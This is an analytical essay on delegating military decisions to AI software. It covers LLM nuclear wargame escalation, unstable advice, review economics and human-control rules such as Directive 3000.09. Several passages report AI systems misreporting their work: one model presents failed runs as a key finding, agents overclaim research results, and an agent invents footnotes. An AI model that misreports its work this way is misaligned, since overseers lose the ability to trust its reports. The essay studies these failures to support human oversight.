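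In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play groups of eight invented nations over 14 simulated days, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to war. Every model escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game, according to the summary in Elbaum and Panter's *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025).

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The available actions included eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model chose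 any of them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, though Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

The game's rules explain some of this. A LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, argues that the game rewarded aggression, and Payne's figures support this. In open-ended games between different models, Claude escalated hard and won every time, while GPT-5.2 showed restraint and lost every time. The game also simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more violent one, which accounts for two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. If a model plays to win under such rules, its values come partly from the game's designer.

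Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models provide data about models but very little about how human leaders would behave. They also don't find the escalation surprising. Books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, and governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, so a model trained on such texts learns a one-sided picture. These are good reasons not to use the games to forecast a real crisis. But a model that drafts plans for a headquarters has learned from the same texts, so the games are still relevant to the quality of its advice.

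In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise states in 151 scenarios by choosing from fixed lists of options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The share of answers recommending nuclear threats or use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Payne's figure is much higher partly because Payne counted a game if either side used a nuclear weapon on any turn, and the games lasted about 16 turns on average, whereas Jensen and colleagues counted single answers.

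Their more important finding for decision support is that the advice was unstable. They asked each model every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. On average, models also chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Differences in nuclear doctrine may justify some of that gap, but they can't explain different answers to an identical question. Jensen and colleagues did not put the scenarios to human experts, who might also disagree with one another. Even so, an officer who asks a model once can't tell whether asking again would produce the opposite advice.

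Users can steer the models to some extent. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 wargame with a small model, Mistral-7B, and told it to think through de-escalation strategies before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent. Reducing its temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, lowered the score by 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that a simple change can reduce escalation in one model, but not that the calmer play was better, because the game did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims. The temperature result is also worrying because few commanders would recognise a randomness setting as a value judgement, yet it changed how forcefully the software acted almost as much as an explicit instruction did.

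*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes an attempt to write values into a model's instructions as numbers. In November 2025, fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives played through an Arctic crisis with ChatGPT playing Russia. The instructions gave weights to Russian priorities and institutions and included a penalty for escalation. The model kept pressuring NATO with legal claims, an oil export ban and deniable undersea operations, but never made a direct nuclear threat. Experts on Russia found it more measured than Russia's real leaders, which Wolfe attributes partly to the penalty. Other numbers had little effect. The weight of Russia's defence ministry rose by 0.1 whenever NATO used force, but this did not noticeably change the model's behaviour from one turn to the next.

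Raising *c* from 50 to 90 in the port-city formula always changes the recommendation from sea to air, but a language model may not change its advice when a number in its instructions changes. A staff that wants the commander's values to affect the advice would have to vary those values and check that the advice changes, or have the model supply only the options and score them with an ordinary program.

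Payne's games are also relevant to the claim that machines should estimate the probabilities. In open-ended games the models forecast their opponents' moves fairly well. Under deadlines they sometimes failed badly, because they predicted continued restraint from GPT-5.2, which then escalated. In one game Gemini wrote that its opponent's empty threats might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it still forecast a milder move. DeWees and colleagues are right that software handles chains of probabilities better than people do, but calculating correctly will not fix an error in the first estimate.

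### Values in the other steps

DeWees and colleagues describe identifying alternatives, outcomes and probabilities as "complicated but unobjectionable". The strongest objection to their division is that these steps also involve value judgements. DeWees and colleagues nearly concede this when they require developers to show that lists of options and probability estimates are not biased towards wanton destruction, since value-free lists and estimates would not need that check.

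Values affect the list of alternatives because software that can generate thousands of plans needs a way to choose which to pursue. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for a mechanised battalion that generates and scores plans together, using the scores of earlier plans to guide the creation of later ones. The scores depend on factors such as force ratios and expected rates of advance, so a measure of success has shaped the list before the commander sees it. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for military language models, warns that optimising for enemy casualties or captured ground risks repeating the mistakes of attrition warfare. If the port city's planning tool scored plans by how soon the first civilians left, it might return a dozen plans that all use the sea route.

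Values also affect which results count as different outcomes. The port-city calculation treats every clash alike. Suppose that the 30 per cent chance of a clash at the docks is really a 27 per cent chance of a scuffle, with a utility of −20, and a 3 per cent chance of a deadly stampede, with a utility of −1,000. The expected utility of the sea route is then 70 − 5.4 − 30, or 34.6. If a clash at the airfield could only be a scuffle, air scores 52 and becomes the better choice. Whoever defined "clash" as a single outcome therefore influenced the choice of route before the commander assigned any values.

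Even estimating a probability can involve a value judgement when the evidence is uncertain. If the evidence fits any chance of a clash from 20 to 40 per cent, the modeller must decide whether to report the midpoint or a more cautious figure. At *c* = 50, reporting 30 per cent favours sea and reporting 40 per cent favours air. The sensible choice depends partly on which mistake would be worse, and the proposal reserves that kind of question for the commander.

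The designers of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had it maximise the chance of winning and ignore the margin. It would therefore choose a 90 per cent chance of a narrow win over an 89 per cent chance of a large one. This design choice hardly matters in a board game, but in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI‑Supported Military Decision‑Making*, Simpson expects the equivalent choice in military software to be highly consequential.

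AlphaGo's most famous move in that match looked like a mistake to expert commentators but proved decisive. Simpson expects military software to produce similar surprises, such as sending a tank into streets where doctrine calls for infantry. The plan might be brilliant, but it breaks the principles a commander would normally use to judge it, so the commander can rely only on the software's general record. Following the plan would also move risk from some soldiers to others. Simpson concludes that responsibility shifts from the commander to the institutions that tested and authorised the system, whereas DeWees and colleagues hold that it stays with whoever set the values.

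Simpson's argument is strongest against software that delivers a finished plan. A system built on the four steps could at least show which estimate the plan depends on. If it recommends the tank because it puts the chance of enemy infantry in the town at 2 per cent, the commander can send a patrol to check. Current language models don't reliably show their reasoning in this way. In Wolfe's wargame, the model was told to give a short rationale each turn, but it mostly described what its move would achieve, without explaining why it had rejected the alternatives.

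The objection rules out the strict version of the division, in which people only make occasional corrections to the first three steps. In a looser version, software can still do most of the listing and counting, provided that people decide what kinds of plan belong on the list, which outcomes to keep separate and how cautious the estimates should be.

### Setting prices before the event

Another objection is that commanders cannot put numbers on outcomes, especially in advance. Few people could say how many points to deduct for a civilian death, and some would refuse to try. DeWees and colleagues reply that every decision to use force implies a trade-off between outcomes, even if nobody states it. They suggest that developers draw out commanders' values by asking them to choose between realistic hypothetical cases.

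The commander may not need exact numbers. In the port city, the commander only needs to know whether *c* is above or below 80, so the staff could ask whether a clash would be more than four-fifths as bad as a smooth evacuation by sea would be good. That question is still hard, but a commander can answer it without settling on an exact value such as 50 or 65. The method works less well when several values are unknown, because then there is no single threshold.

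A more serious difficulty is that values depend on circumstances the commander did not foresee. Suppose the commander sets *c* at 50 on Monday and ceasefire talks open on Tuesday. A clash could now wreck the talks, and the commander would put *c* at 120 if anyone asked. The software still uses 50 and recommends sailing. DeWees and colleagues want commanders to be able to adjust their values, but that helps only if somebody notices that the values are out of date.

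The timing matters because DeWees and colleagues also suggest that subordinates, and potentially machines, could use a commander's stored values to make trade-offs when the commander is absent, which would let systems work at machine speed. Such a system could move from "approve" to "report" or beyond on the scale of automation while its owners still described the commander as in charge of the values. Stored values suit short, repetitive decisions in which little changes between recording the values and using them. An evacuation that takes days to prepare gives the staff time to ask the commander again, so there is little reason to rely on old answers.

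### Options without a recommendation

French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, propose that software generate options and set out the advantages and drawbacks of each, but never decide or offer only one course of action. They worry that a single option becomes "the voice of authority", which people under stress may follow without thinking. The software could also challenge assumptions, point out gaps in reasoning and remind troops of the rules of engagement. People would interpret those rules, because a legal act can still be wrong.

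French and Lindsay draw partly on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which participants were less likely to follow a corrupt authority when another person questioned the orders. They hope that software could fill this role, for example by flagging that a car appears to be civilian and that nobody has fired from it. They argue by analogy and report no test of such a system with troops.

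Both proposals have software draft the options and leave valuing to people. In the four-step model, once the commander has supplied the values, the software can add up the scores and identify the highest-scoring option. In the option-generator model, the commander compares the plans directly. On the original ten-level scale, this is roughly the difference between level 4, where the computer recommends one option, and level 2 or 3, where it offers several.

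A single score can hide the trade-off behind it, but somebody has to state that trade-off to produce the score, and another officer can then check it. A list of advantages and drawbacks keeps the trade-off in view, but the commander can settle it by instinct without ever saying how bad a clash would have to be to rule out the sea route. A staff could combine the two approaches by showing several plans, the estimates behind them and the value of *c* at which the best choice changes.

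Neither proposal solves the problem of the missing corridor. French and Lindsay expect an option generator to help people escape false dilemmas, in which they see only two of the available choices. But a list of only sea and air would satisfy their rule against single options and still reinforce a false dilemma. A list of three could fail in the same way if the third option were a slightly later sailing.

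One easy safeguard is to let software and staff reject the list. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice and asked for an alternative. Models chose it in 40 of 136 answers. In the arms-control scenarios, where the listed choices were to cooperate or not, they chose it in 14 of 24 answers and proposed conditional cooperation every time. Most of the 40 alternatives were close to something already on the list, so the extra choice doesn't guarantee a new idea, but conditional cooperation is the same sort of plan as the corridor. The port city's officers could also write down their own options before opening the software's list. If one of them had written "negotiate", the staff would have had to explain why the software left it out.

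## How data, clear goals and the cost of error limit delegation

A headquarters could sensibly let software estimate how long a ship takes to load but not how a crowd will behave at the docks, even though both estimates are the same kind of step in a decision. Avi Goldfarb, a professor of marketing, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, explain such differences by the quality of the available data and how clearly someone can state the goal.

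### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) begin with the claim that machine learning has brought down the price of prediction. They define prediction as filling in missing information from the information at hand, which covers much more than forecasting. A program that labels a vehicle in a photograph predicts the label, and a translation program predicts the words in the other language.

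Their next premise is that prediction needs data that is relevant, unbiased and free of tampering. A population model trained on thousands of examples from hurricane evacuations may still have no data on residents who have to leave under fire.

Goldfarb and Lindsay then argue that a prediction is not enough to decide what to do. Somebody also has to judge what the possible outcomes are worth, which in a military setting means setting objectives and limits such as the rules of engagement. When a good becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, so cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. They expect a fall in the cost of prediction to raise the demand for judgement in the same way, because somebody has to decide how to act on each new prediction.

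Sometimes a person can make that judgement once and apply it to many cases. In medicine, some diagnoses lead straight to a treatment, which a developer could write into the software. The right treatment for diabetes or depression depends much more on the patient, so a doctor has to judge each case. Lindsay (2023) argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* that full automation may be feasible if somebody can state an "if X, then Y" rule in advance and there are plenty of data for telling whether X is true.

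The last premise is that war often fails this test. Wars are rare, so they supply few examples, and information about them is often missing or unreliable. Allies, politicians and commanders may also disagree about the goal. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that relying more on AI will make people more important in war, a conclusion they kept in the peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Prediction and Judgment* (2021).

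The premises give good reason to think that a force will need more judgement, but not that it will have more. A headquarters that buys prediction software may also cut the officers who would have judged its predictions. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect even junior personnel to assess the data behind a prediction and weigh its political consequences. That is a lot to ask of someone whose training on the software lasted six hours, like the Army's basic Maven course.

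### The four cells

Goldfarb and Lindsay combine the two conditions in a table. The wording here is slightly simplified, and the examples in brackets are theirs.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goal | Automate (logistics and administration) | Risky to automate (targeting errors) |
| Difficult judgement | Team people with machines (intelligence and planning) | Leave to people (strategy and command) |

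The port city has tasks in every cell. Software can produce a loading plan for the ships because their capacities are known and the goal is clear. The disinformation detector also has a clear goal, to flag hostile posts, but automating this task is risky because there may be few reliable examples from this city. Interpreting thousands of reports about the city's mood requires both people and software. People should decide whether to open talks with the opposing force.

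Delegating a task with a clear goal but poor data is risky, and the risk is easy to overlook because the clear goal makes the task look ready for automation. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians after a false positive. The weapon's instructions may be precise, but its data are too poor for it to follow them safely.

Goldfarb and Lindsay put intelligence and planning in the teaming cell because these tasks have plentiful data that is hard to use. Sensors and reporting systems produce more than a staff can read, but records of where an item came from and how it was collected may be missing or misleading. The data can also lose relevance when the mission changes. A year of traffic records is useful for moving supply convoys, but much less useful for predicting which roads frightened families will take. Somebody has to notice such changes, and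 Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that guiding and auditing the software in this way takes a great deal of effort.

"Intelligence and planning" is too broad a category for one cell, though. Software can almost be left to count the ships in a harbour from clear satellite images, but estimating whether an enemy commander will honour a ceasefire takes a lot of judgement and relies on sparse data. Planning tasks differ in the same way. In the Air Force's DASH experiments, software did well at combining aircraft, weapons and routes, a task for which officers could say what made a plan workable. The table is therefore more useful for small tasks than for whole staff departments.

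The table also compares people with machines, so a task can go to people even if they do it badly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that they were overwhelmingly overconfident in their intuitions. Sparse data make human estimates worse too, and a headquarters that moves a task from software to people still has to test those people.

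Forecasts of rare events are hard to test. Friedman points out that if a general gives a 70 per cent chance of victory and then loses, nobody can tell whether the general judged badly or was unlucky. The usual solution is to check across many judgements whether events rated at 70 per cent happen about 70 per cent of the time. A staff could keep such a record for both its officers and its software, but it would gather enough cases quickly only for frequent events such as road closures.

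### How an enemy can change the task

A task that is suitable for delegation can become unsuitable if an enemy has reason to interfere with it. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a capable adversary to respond to good prediction by changing the problem. The adversary can adopt tactics absent from the training data, pursue unexpected aims or poison the data.

Lindsay traces this concern to David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from an advisory panel on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned missile shield. Parnas argued that nobody could write software to aim at enemy missiles without making assumptions about them, and that the enemy could make those assumptions wrong on the day of battle. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use, either. Armed forces usually repair such faults in the field. Programmers flew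 to Navy ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam they left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

Machine learning copes better with variety than the software with hand-written rules that Parnas was criticising, but the enemy can still change the targets. Military analysis usually allows more time than missile defence, so staff can repair a failing tool if they notice the failure.

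It can be difficult to notice that a detector has become less reliable. The invented detector searches 10,000 vehicles for 100 missile launchers, finds 90 of them and raises 495 false alarms. If the enemy covers its launchers with tarpaulins and the detector's sensitivity falls by half, it finds 45 launchers and misses 55. The false alarms continue, so the total number of alerts only drops from 585 to 540. An analyst could easily put that 8 per cent fall down to chance, even though the task has moved from "automate" to "risky to automate".

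Checking a random sample of the unflagged vehicles would not help much, because the 55 missed launchers are among 9,460 vehicles and a sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average. The staff would do better to compare the detector's results with a source that tarpaulins do not affect, such as intercepted signals.

Poisoned data can be even more misleading because it adds to the quantity of data. If the opposing force posts thousands of messages claiming that the docks are safe, the port city's sentiment feed has more data but gives a worse estimate. Data should count as "plentiful" in the table only if it is also trustworthy.

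An adversary can also make a clear goal ambiguous. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to respond to efficient targeting by presenting targets that are morally harder to attack. If fighters mix with the crowd at the docks, an instruction to keep the evacuation route secure no longer settles what the troops should do, and software that follows it applies a judgement the commander made about a different situation.

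### What language models have changed

The 2020 argument came before language models that could do much analytic work. These models somewhat weaken both of its conditions. They bring general knowledge to subjects on which a headquarters has no dataset of its own, and they accept loosely stated goals, such as a request to summarise what matters most in 500 reports.

The change affects goals less than it appears to. A model given a vague goal still produces an answer, as in the simulated crises, but the answer depends on values that nobody on the staff has stated.

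Some of the best evidence on how well models do analytic work comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave AI agents three real tasks from its employees' work in February 2026: rebuilding the web interface of an economic model, writing an article from survey results and moving a finished article onto two websites. The agents failed all three. The rebuilt interface worked, but many of its economic projections were far from those of the original. The agent that moved the article made up the footnotes.

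Epoch widened the test in October to six models and 11 tasks, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received roughly what a new employee would, including its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help. According to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its staff. These models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments or interpreting results. Epoch had dropped the task of drawing a basic chart because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

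In November Epoch tested six models again, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. These two lead Epoch's index of general AI capability, but Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...* that none of the six met the employee standard.

The leading models' score of 65 per cent in October does not mean that software could take over 65 per cent of the work. Hong and colleagues explain that a model may earn its points on the easier criteria, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of the October outputs if a person had submitted it. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* similarly argues that high scores on tests made of well-defined, self-contained tasks would mean that people delegate more of their work, but not that software does the whole job.

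The results fit Goldfarb and Lindsay's table fairly well. Models have advanced furthest on tasks where someone supplies the data and can say what a good result looks like. Much routine data analysis that needed close teamwork in 2020 is now near the "automate" cell, while deciding what to investigate and interpreting the findings have not moved as close to it. Hong and colleagues expect models to produce acceptable work on more tasks, as Fable 5.1 did with the chart, so any boundary based on these tests may soon be out of date.

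Epoch's tests are an imperfect guide to how well models would work in a headquarters. They are harder than normal staff work because they forbid human help, whereas an officer can correct a staff draft halfway through. But they are easier in another way, because nobody was trying to deceive the models.

Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about using AI, is more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers the model almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still finds important gaps, but they are harder to describe because they no longer come from simple errors or invented facts. This is compatible with Epoch's results, since work can be expert in most respects and still contain a flaw that makes it unusable. Such gaps also make the work harder to check, because officers can learn to look for invented facts more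 easily than for faults that are hard to describe.

GPT-6 Astra made this sort of error in one of the October tasks. While running a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An unrest warning tool could make the same mistake if the port city's mobile network went down and the tool treated the missing data as a sign of calm.

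A staff also cannot rely on the software to report such failures. In another Epoch test, agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", report that the agents' best attempts produced 15 per cent of the improvement achieved by the published technique.

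### When review is worth its cost

The table leaves out what happens when software is wrong. A cabin list and a plan for distributing a ship's load both have plentiful data and a clear goal, but a mistake in the list causes an argument and a mistake in the load could capsize the ship. One way to include the cost of error is to ask when a person should review the software's output before anyone uses it. Review pays when

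(*e*ₘ − *e*ᵣ) × *C* > *r* + *d*

where *e*ₘ is the machine's error rate without review, *e*ᵣ is the error rate that remains after review, *C* is the cost of an error, *r* is the cost of reviewing one output and *d* is the cost of the delay. The left side is the average loss that review prevents and the right side is what it costs. Dividing *r* + *d* by the reduction in the error rate gives the value of *C* above which review is worthwhile.

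The figures below are invented for illustration. The unit is the combined cost of review and delay in the first row.

| Error rate without review | Error rate with review | Review and delay (*r* + *d*) | Review pays if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 1 | about 33 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 1 | 200 |
| 5% | 2% | 6 | 200 |

If a reviewer catches only one error in ten, errors must be six times as harmful to justify review as they would if the reviewer caught six in ten. The more harm a delay does, the more harmful errors must be for review to be worthwhile. Holding a sailing order for an hour may do little harm on a quiet night and a great deal during shelling, so the same headquarters could be right to review the order in the first case and skip the review in the second. Experiments are needed to find out how many errors officers catch. If they overturn more correct outputs than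 wrong ones, *e*ᵣ is higher than *e*ₘ and review is never worthwhile.

A staff can measure these rates for a detector that labels thousands of images a day, but not for advice on ordering an evacuation, which it may need once in a decade. It can still use the formula to work out how small an improvement would justify the review. If a wrong order would do 10,000 times as much harm as the review and the delay together, review is worthwhile as long as it prevents more than one error in 10,000 orders, and few officers would need an experiment to accept that it does.

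### Independent analysis for the worst errors

The formula uses a single *C*, which assumes that all errors cost the same. This can make review look much more valuable than it is. In another invented example, software produces 1,000 outputs. Of these, 40 contain small errors that cost 10 each, and 10 contain grave errors that cost 1,000 each. A reviewer catches 30 of the small errors and none of the grave ones, so the error rate falls from 5 to 2 per cent, as in the first row of the table.

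The average error costs 208, so the formula gives a saving from review of about 6.2 per output, at a cost of 1. But the 30 errors the reviewer prevented were all small and would have cost 300 in total, or 0.3 per output. Review costs more than three times what it saves, and all the grave errors remain.

Reviewers who work from the software's draft are likely to miss omissions like this. They can see a wrong date or an impossible fuel figure, but nothing in the draft shows them what it left out. In the port city, even a very careful reading of the draft would not have restored the residents' warnings.

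Independent analysis can catch such errors. An analyst works on the question from the original material before seeing the software's answer, and the staff then compares the two. In the invented example, suppose this costs 3 per output and uncovers half of the grave errors. It would prevent losses of 5,000 over the 1,000 outputs, or 5 per output, which is more than it costs, even though it costs three times as much as review. GPT-6 Astra's mistaken finding shows why the analyst needs the original material. The result about weak models looked plausible in the write-up, but anyone who opened the runs would have seen blank answers.

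The analysis needs independent sources as well as an independent author. An analyst who starts from the port city's sentiment feed will lack the same posts as the software and will probably agree with it, which would give the commander false reassurance. A second copy of the same model is not a good substitute, because it may well repeat the first one's mistakes. A different company's model may help more, although it will have learned from many of the same texts.

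No staff could repeat all of its software's work by hand, and doing so would defeat the software's purpose. Independent analysis makes sense for the few outputs where an error would have serious consequences and a reader of the draft would probably miss it.

### Questions to ask about a task

Before deciding how much autonomy to allow, a headquarters can ask six questions about the task:

- Data: does the software have enough reliable data from conditions like the present ones?
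- Clarity of goal: can somebody state in advance what a good result would be, including what the software must avoid?
- Checkability: can a person find out whether an output is right without relying on the same software, and how soon?
- Reversibility: if the output is wrong, can the force undo what it did as a result?
- Time: how long will the answer stay useful, and does that leave room for review or independent analysis?
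- Adversary: who would gain by misleading the software, and would the staff notice?

The staff should ask the six questions again whenever the mission or the enemy's behaviour changes. They should not combine the answers into a score, because one bad answer can outweigh five good ones. For example, a message sending residents to the docks could still need a commander's approval even if the other five answers were good, because it is so hard to reverse.

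## What human control means and what the rules require

The six questions help a headquarters decide how much autonomy to give a tool, but it must also follow its government's rules. Those rules describe the human role in several phrases that sound alike but require different things. Officials wrote most of them for weapons, so it is often unclear how far they apply to software that only advises.

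### In the loop and on the loop

A human is "in the loop" when a process cannot finish without their action, and "on the loop" when it runs by itself while they watch and can stop it. If nobody has either role, humans are "out of the loop". On the shortened scale of automation, "in the loop" corresponds to "approve" and "on the loop" roughly to "veto".

*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the Pentagon should stop using the phrase, mainly because whether a human is in the loop depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. People disagree in the same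 way about a pilot who gives an uncrewed aircraft its initial order and leaves it to carry the order out. Some would say the pilot is on the loop, while Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would say the pilot is out of it.

In the port city case, whether a human was in the loop also depends on which step the term refers to. The commander who signed the order to sail was in the loop for that decision, but nobody was in or on the loop when the filter dropped the residents' posts.

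DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no standard for what the person does. An officer is in the loop whether they approve a plan after two seconds or spend an hour questioning it. The phrase also draws attention away from people who act earlier, such as a system's designers and testers, and tempts policymakers to add a person at the end and consider the problem solved.

### Judgment, involvement and control

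The main American rule, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human in the loop. Liang (2026) points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon has never clearly defined those levels. American diplomats have defended the vagueness by arguing that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. Commanders can also exercise judgment well before the strike. A commander who studies an area and then launches a missile that finds its own target has exercised judgment, even though nobody controls the missile after launch.

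The British term is "context-appropriate human involvement", which the Ministry of Defence adopted in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can be involved by supervising the system in real time or by setting limits on it beforehand. For example, an officer might let a warship's guns fire by themselves at incoming missiles, but only within a chosen zone and period. Like the American phrase, the British term lets human involvement vary and sets no minimum.

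"Meaningful human control" is an attempt at a minimum. The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013, and most later versions require a person with four things:

- time to consider what the system proposes
- information about how it reached the proposal and what it left out
- competence to judge that information
- authority to change or stop what the system does

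The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different test in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Under their "tracking" condition, the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Under their "tracing" condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. A designer or a senior commander could therefore supply the control in advance, even if someone else operates the system.

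DiNapoli wants meaningful human control to guide Pentagon policy on developing, selecting and engaging targets, and thinks existing American rules, though scattered, already amount to such a standard.

### An officer who approves a ranked list

Suppose the port city's headquarters has decided to sail, but the ships cannot take everyone at once. Software ranks twelve districts for evacuation. An officer sees each district's name, rank and confidence score, and has ten minutes to approve the list. Residents of one district have been posting that shells are landing there. The disinformation detector flagged their posts, the sentiment feed dropped them, and the district is now eleventh on the list the officer approves.

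The officer had authority, because nothing stopped them from changing the order. Ten minutes for twelve districts is 50 seconds each, enough to read the list but not to call anyone. The officer knew the city well but had never learned that the feed drops posts, and the screen did not show this. More time would not have helped, because the screen had nothing more to study, so a lack of information can make the other three conditions worthless.

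The list also fails the philosophers' test. It does not track the danger to residents, which is the commander's reason for ranking the districts. No one can trace the result to a person who understood it, either. The developer knew about the filter but did not know that a headquarters would use the feed to order an evacuation, and the officer did not know about the filter.

| Term | What it asks for | Does the officer's approval satisfy it? |
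|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A person must act before the process can finish | Yes |
| Human on the loop | A person watches and can stop the process | Yes, and the officer could have done even less |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Judgment suited to the weapon and the situation | Unclear, as there is no minimum and the rule covers only force |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | Supervision or limits set in advance, depending on context | Unclear, for the same reasons |
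| Meaningful human control | Time, information, competence and authority | No |

Commanders routinely approve their officers' lists without knowing how they were made, but they can ask what a list leaves out, and a competent officer will mention the missing posts. This is one reply to the objection that the stricter standard would condemn ordinary staff work. Software can offer a similar check if it shows the dropped posts by district and lets the officer rerun the ranking with them restored. The officer would not need to understand the model's mathematics or check all twelve districts, because one district with 400 dropped posts would stand out.

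### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Its definition of an autonomous weapon is similar to the Red Cross's and includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual target or specific group of targets. The directive permits both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

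Both kinds must be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off. The directive also requires technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can inspect and explain.

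Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The exceptions include supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, if those systems fire only at objects such as missiles and not at people. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission, setting or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

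This last rule would suit decision support well. Maven's operators replaced Claude with other companies' models, which changed a substantial part of the system's algorithms within months. An autonomous weapon might have needed two new senior reviews after a comparable change. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it required no new reviews for Maven, which is advisory software.

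### The gap and the proposed repairs

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways consider that exclusion a mistake. Like Nadibaidze and colleagues, they worry that advisory systems have escaped scrutiny, and they add that these systems work so fast that their output is hard to check.

The directive does cover some decision-support software. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes autonomy used to identify potential targets, bring them to an operator's attention and rank those the operator has selected. Software that does these jobs inside a weapon system must meet the rules on testing, controls and training, although it is exempt from senior review. If a headquarters runs very similar software on a separate platform, the directive may not apply at all.

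Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to advisory systems. They want a named person in the chain of command to be accountable for every engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended lethal force. Operators would carefully review each AI-generated target at each stage, the system would keep readable records of its reasoning, and lawyers would review the system as a means or method of warfare. Beyond the directive, they propose better training, standards for buying such systems and more research on security.

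They also describe what a good system might do. An analyst asks for ways to strike a target that is about to move, using only aircraft already in the area. The software offers an option, displays a warning that the available bomb has a larger blast radius, and updates its estimate of civilian harm. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer can then weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes. All three have much more control than the officer with the twelve districts, because the software showed them the most important drawback.

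The speed that armed forces want from such software will make it hard to review every target carefully. At the pace Army leaders hoped for, a small cell would have little more than a minute per target. The Pentagon would have to accept fewer targets, employ more reviewers or let the review become a formality.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to treat targeting software as a weapon, defined to include any software agent that can select and engage targets by itself once activated. This would leave out most decision support, including Maven as CSIS has described it, where a user picks the target and orders the strike. But *Defining Autonomy* also says that the directive would then cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction. That scope is probably too broad to enforce, since it could include a tool that forecasts the weather for an air raid.

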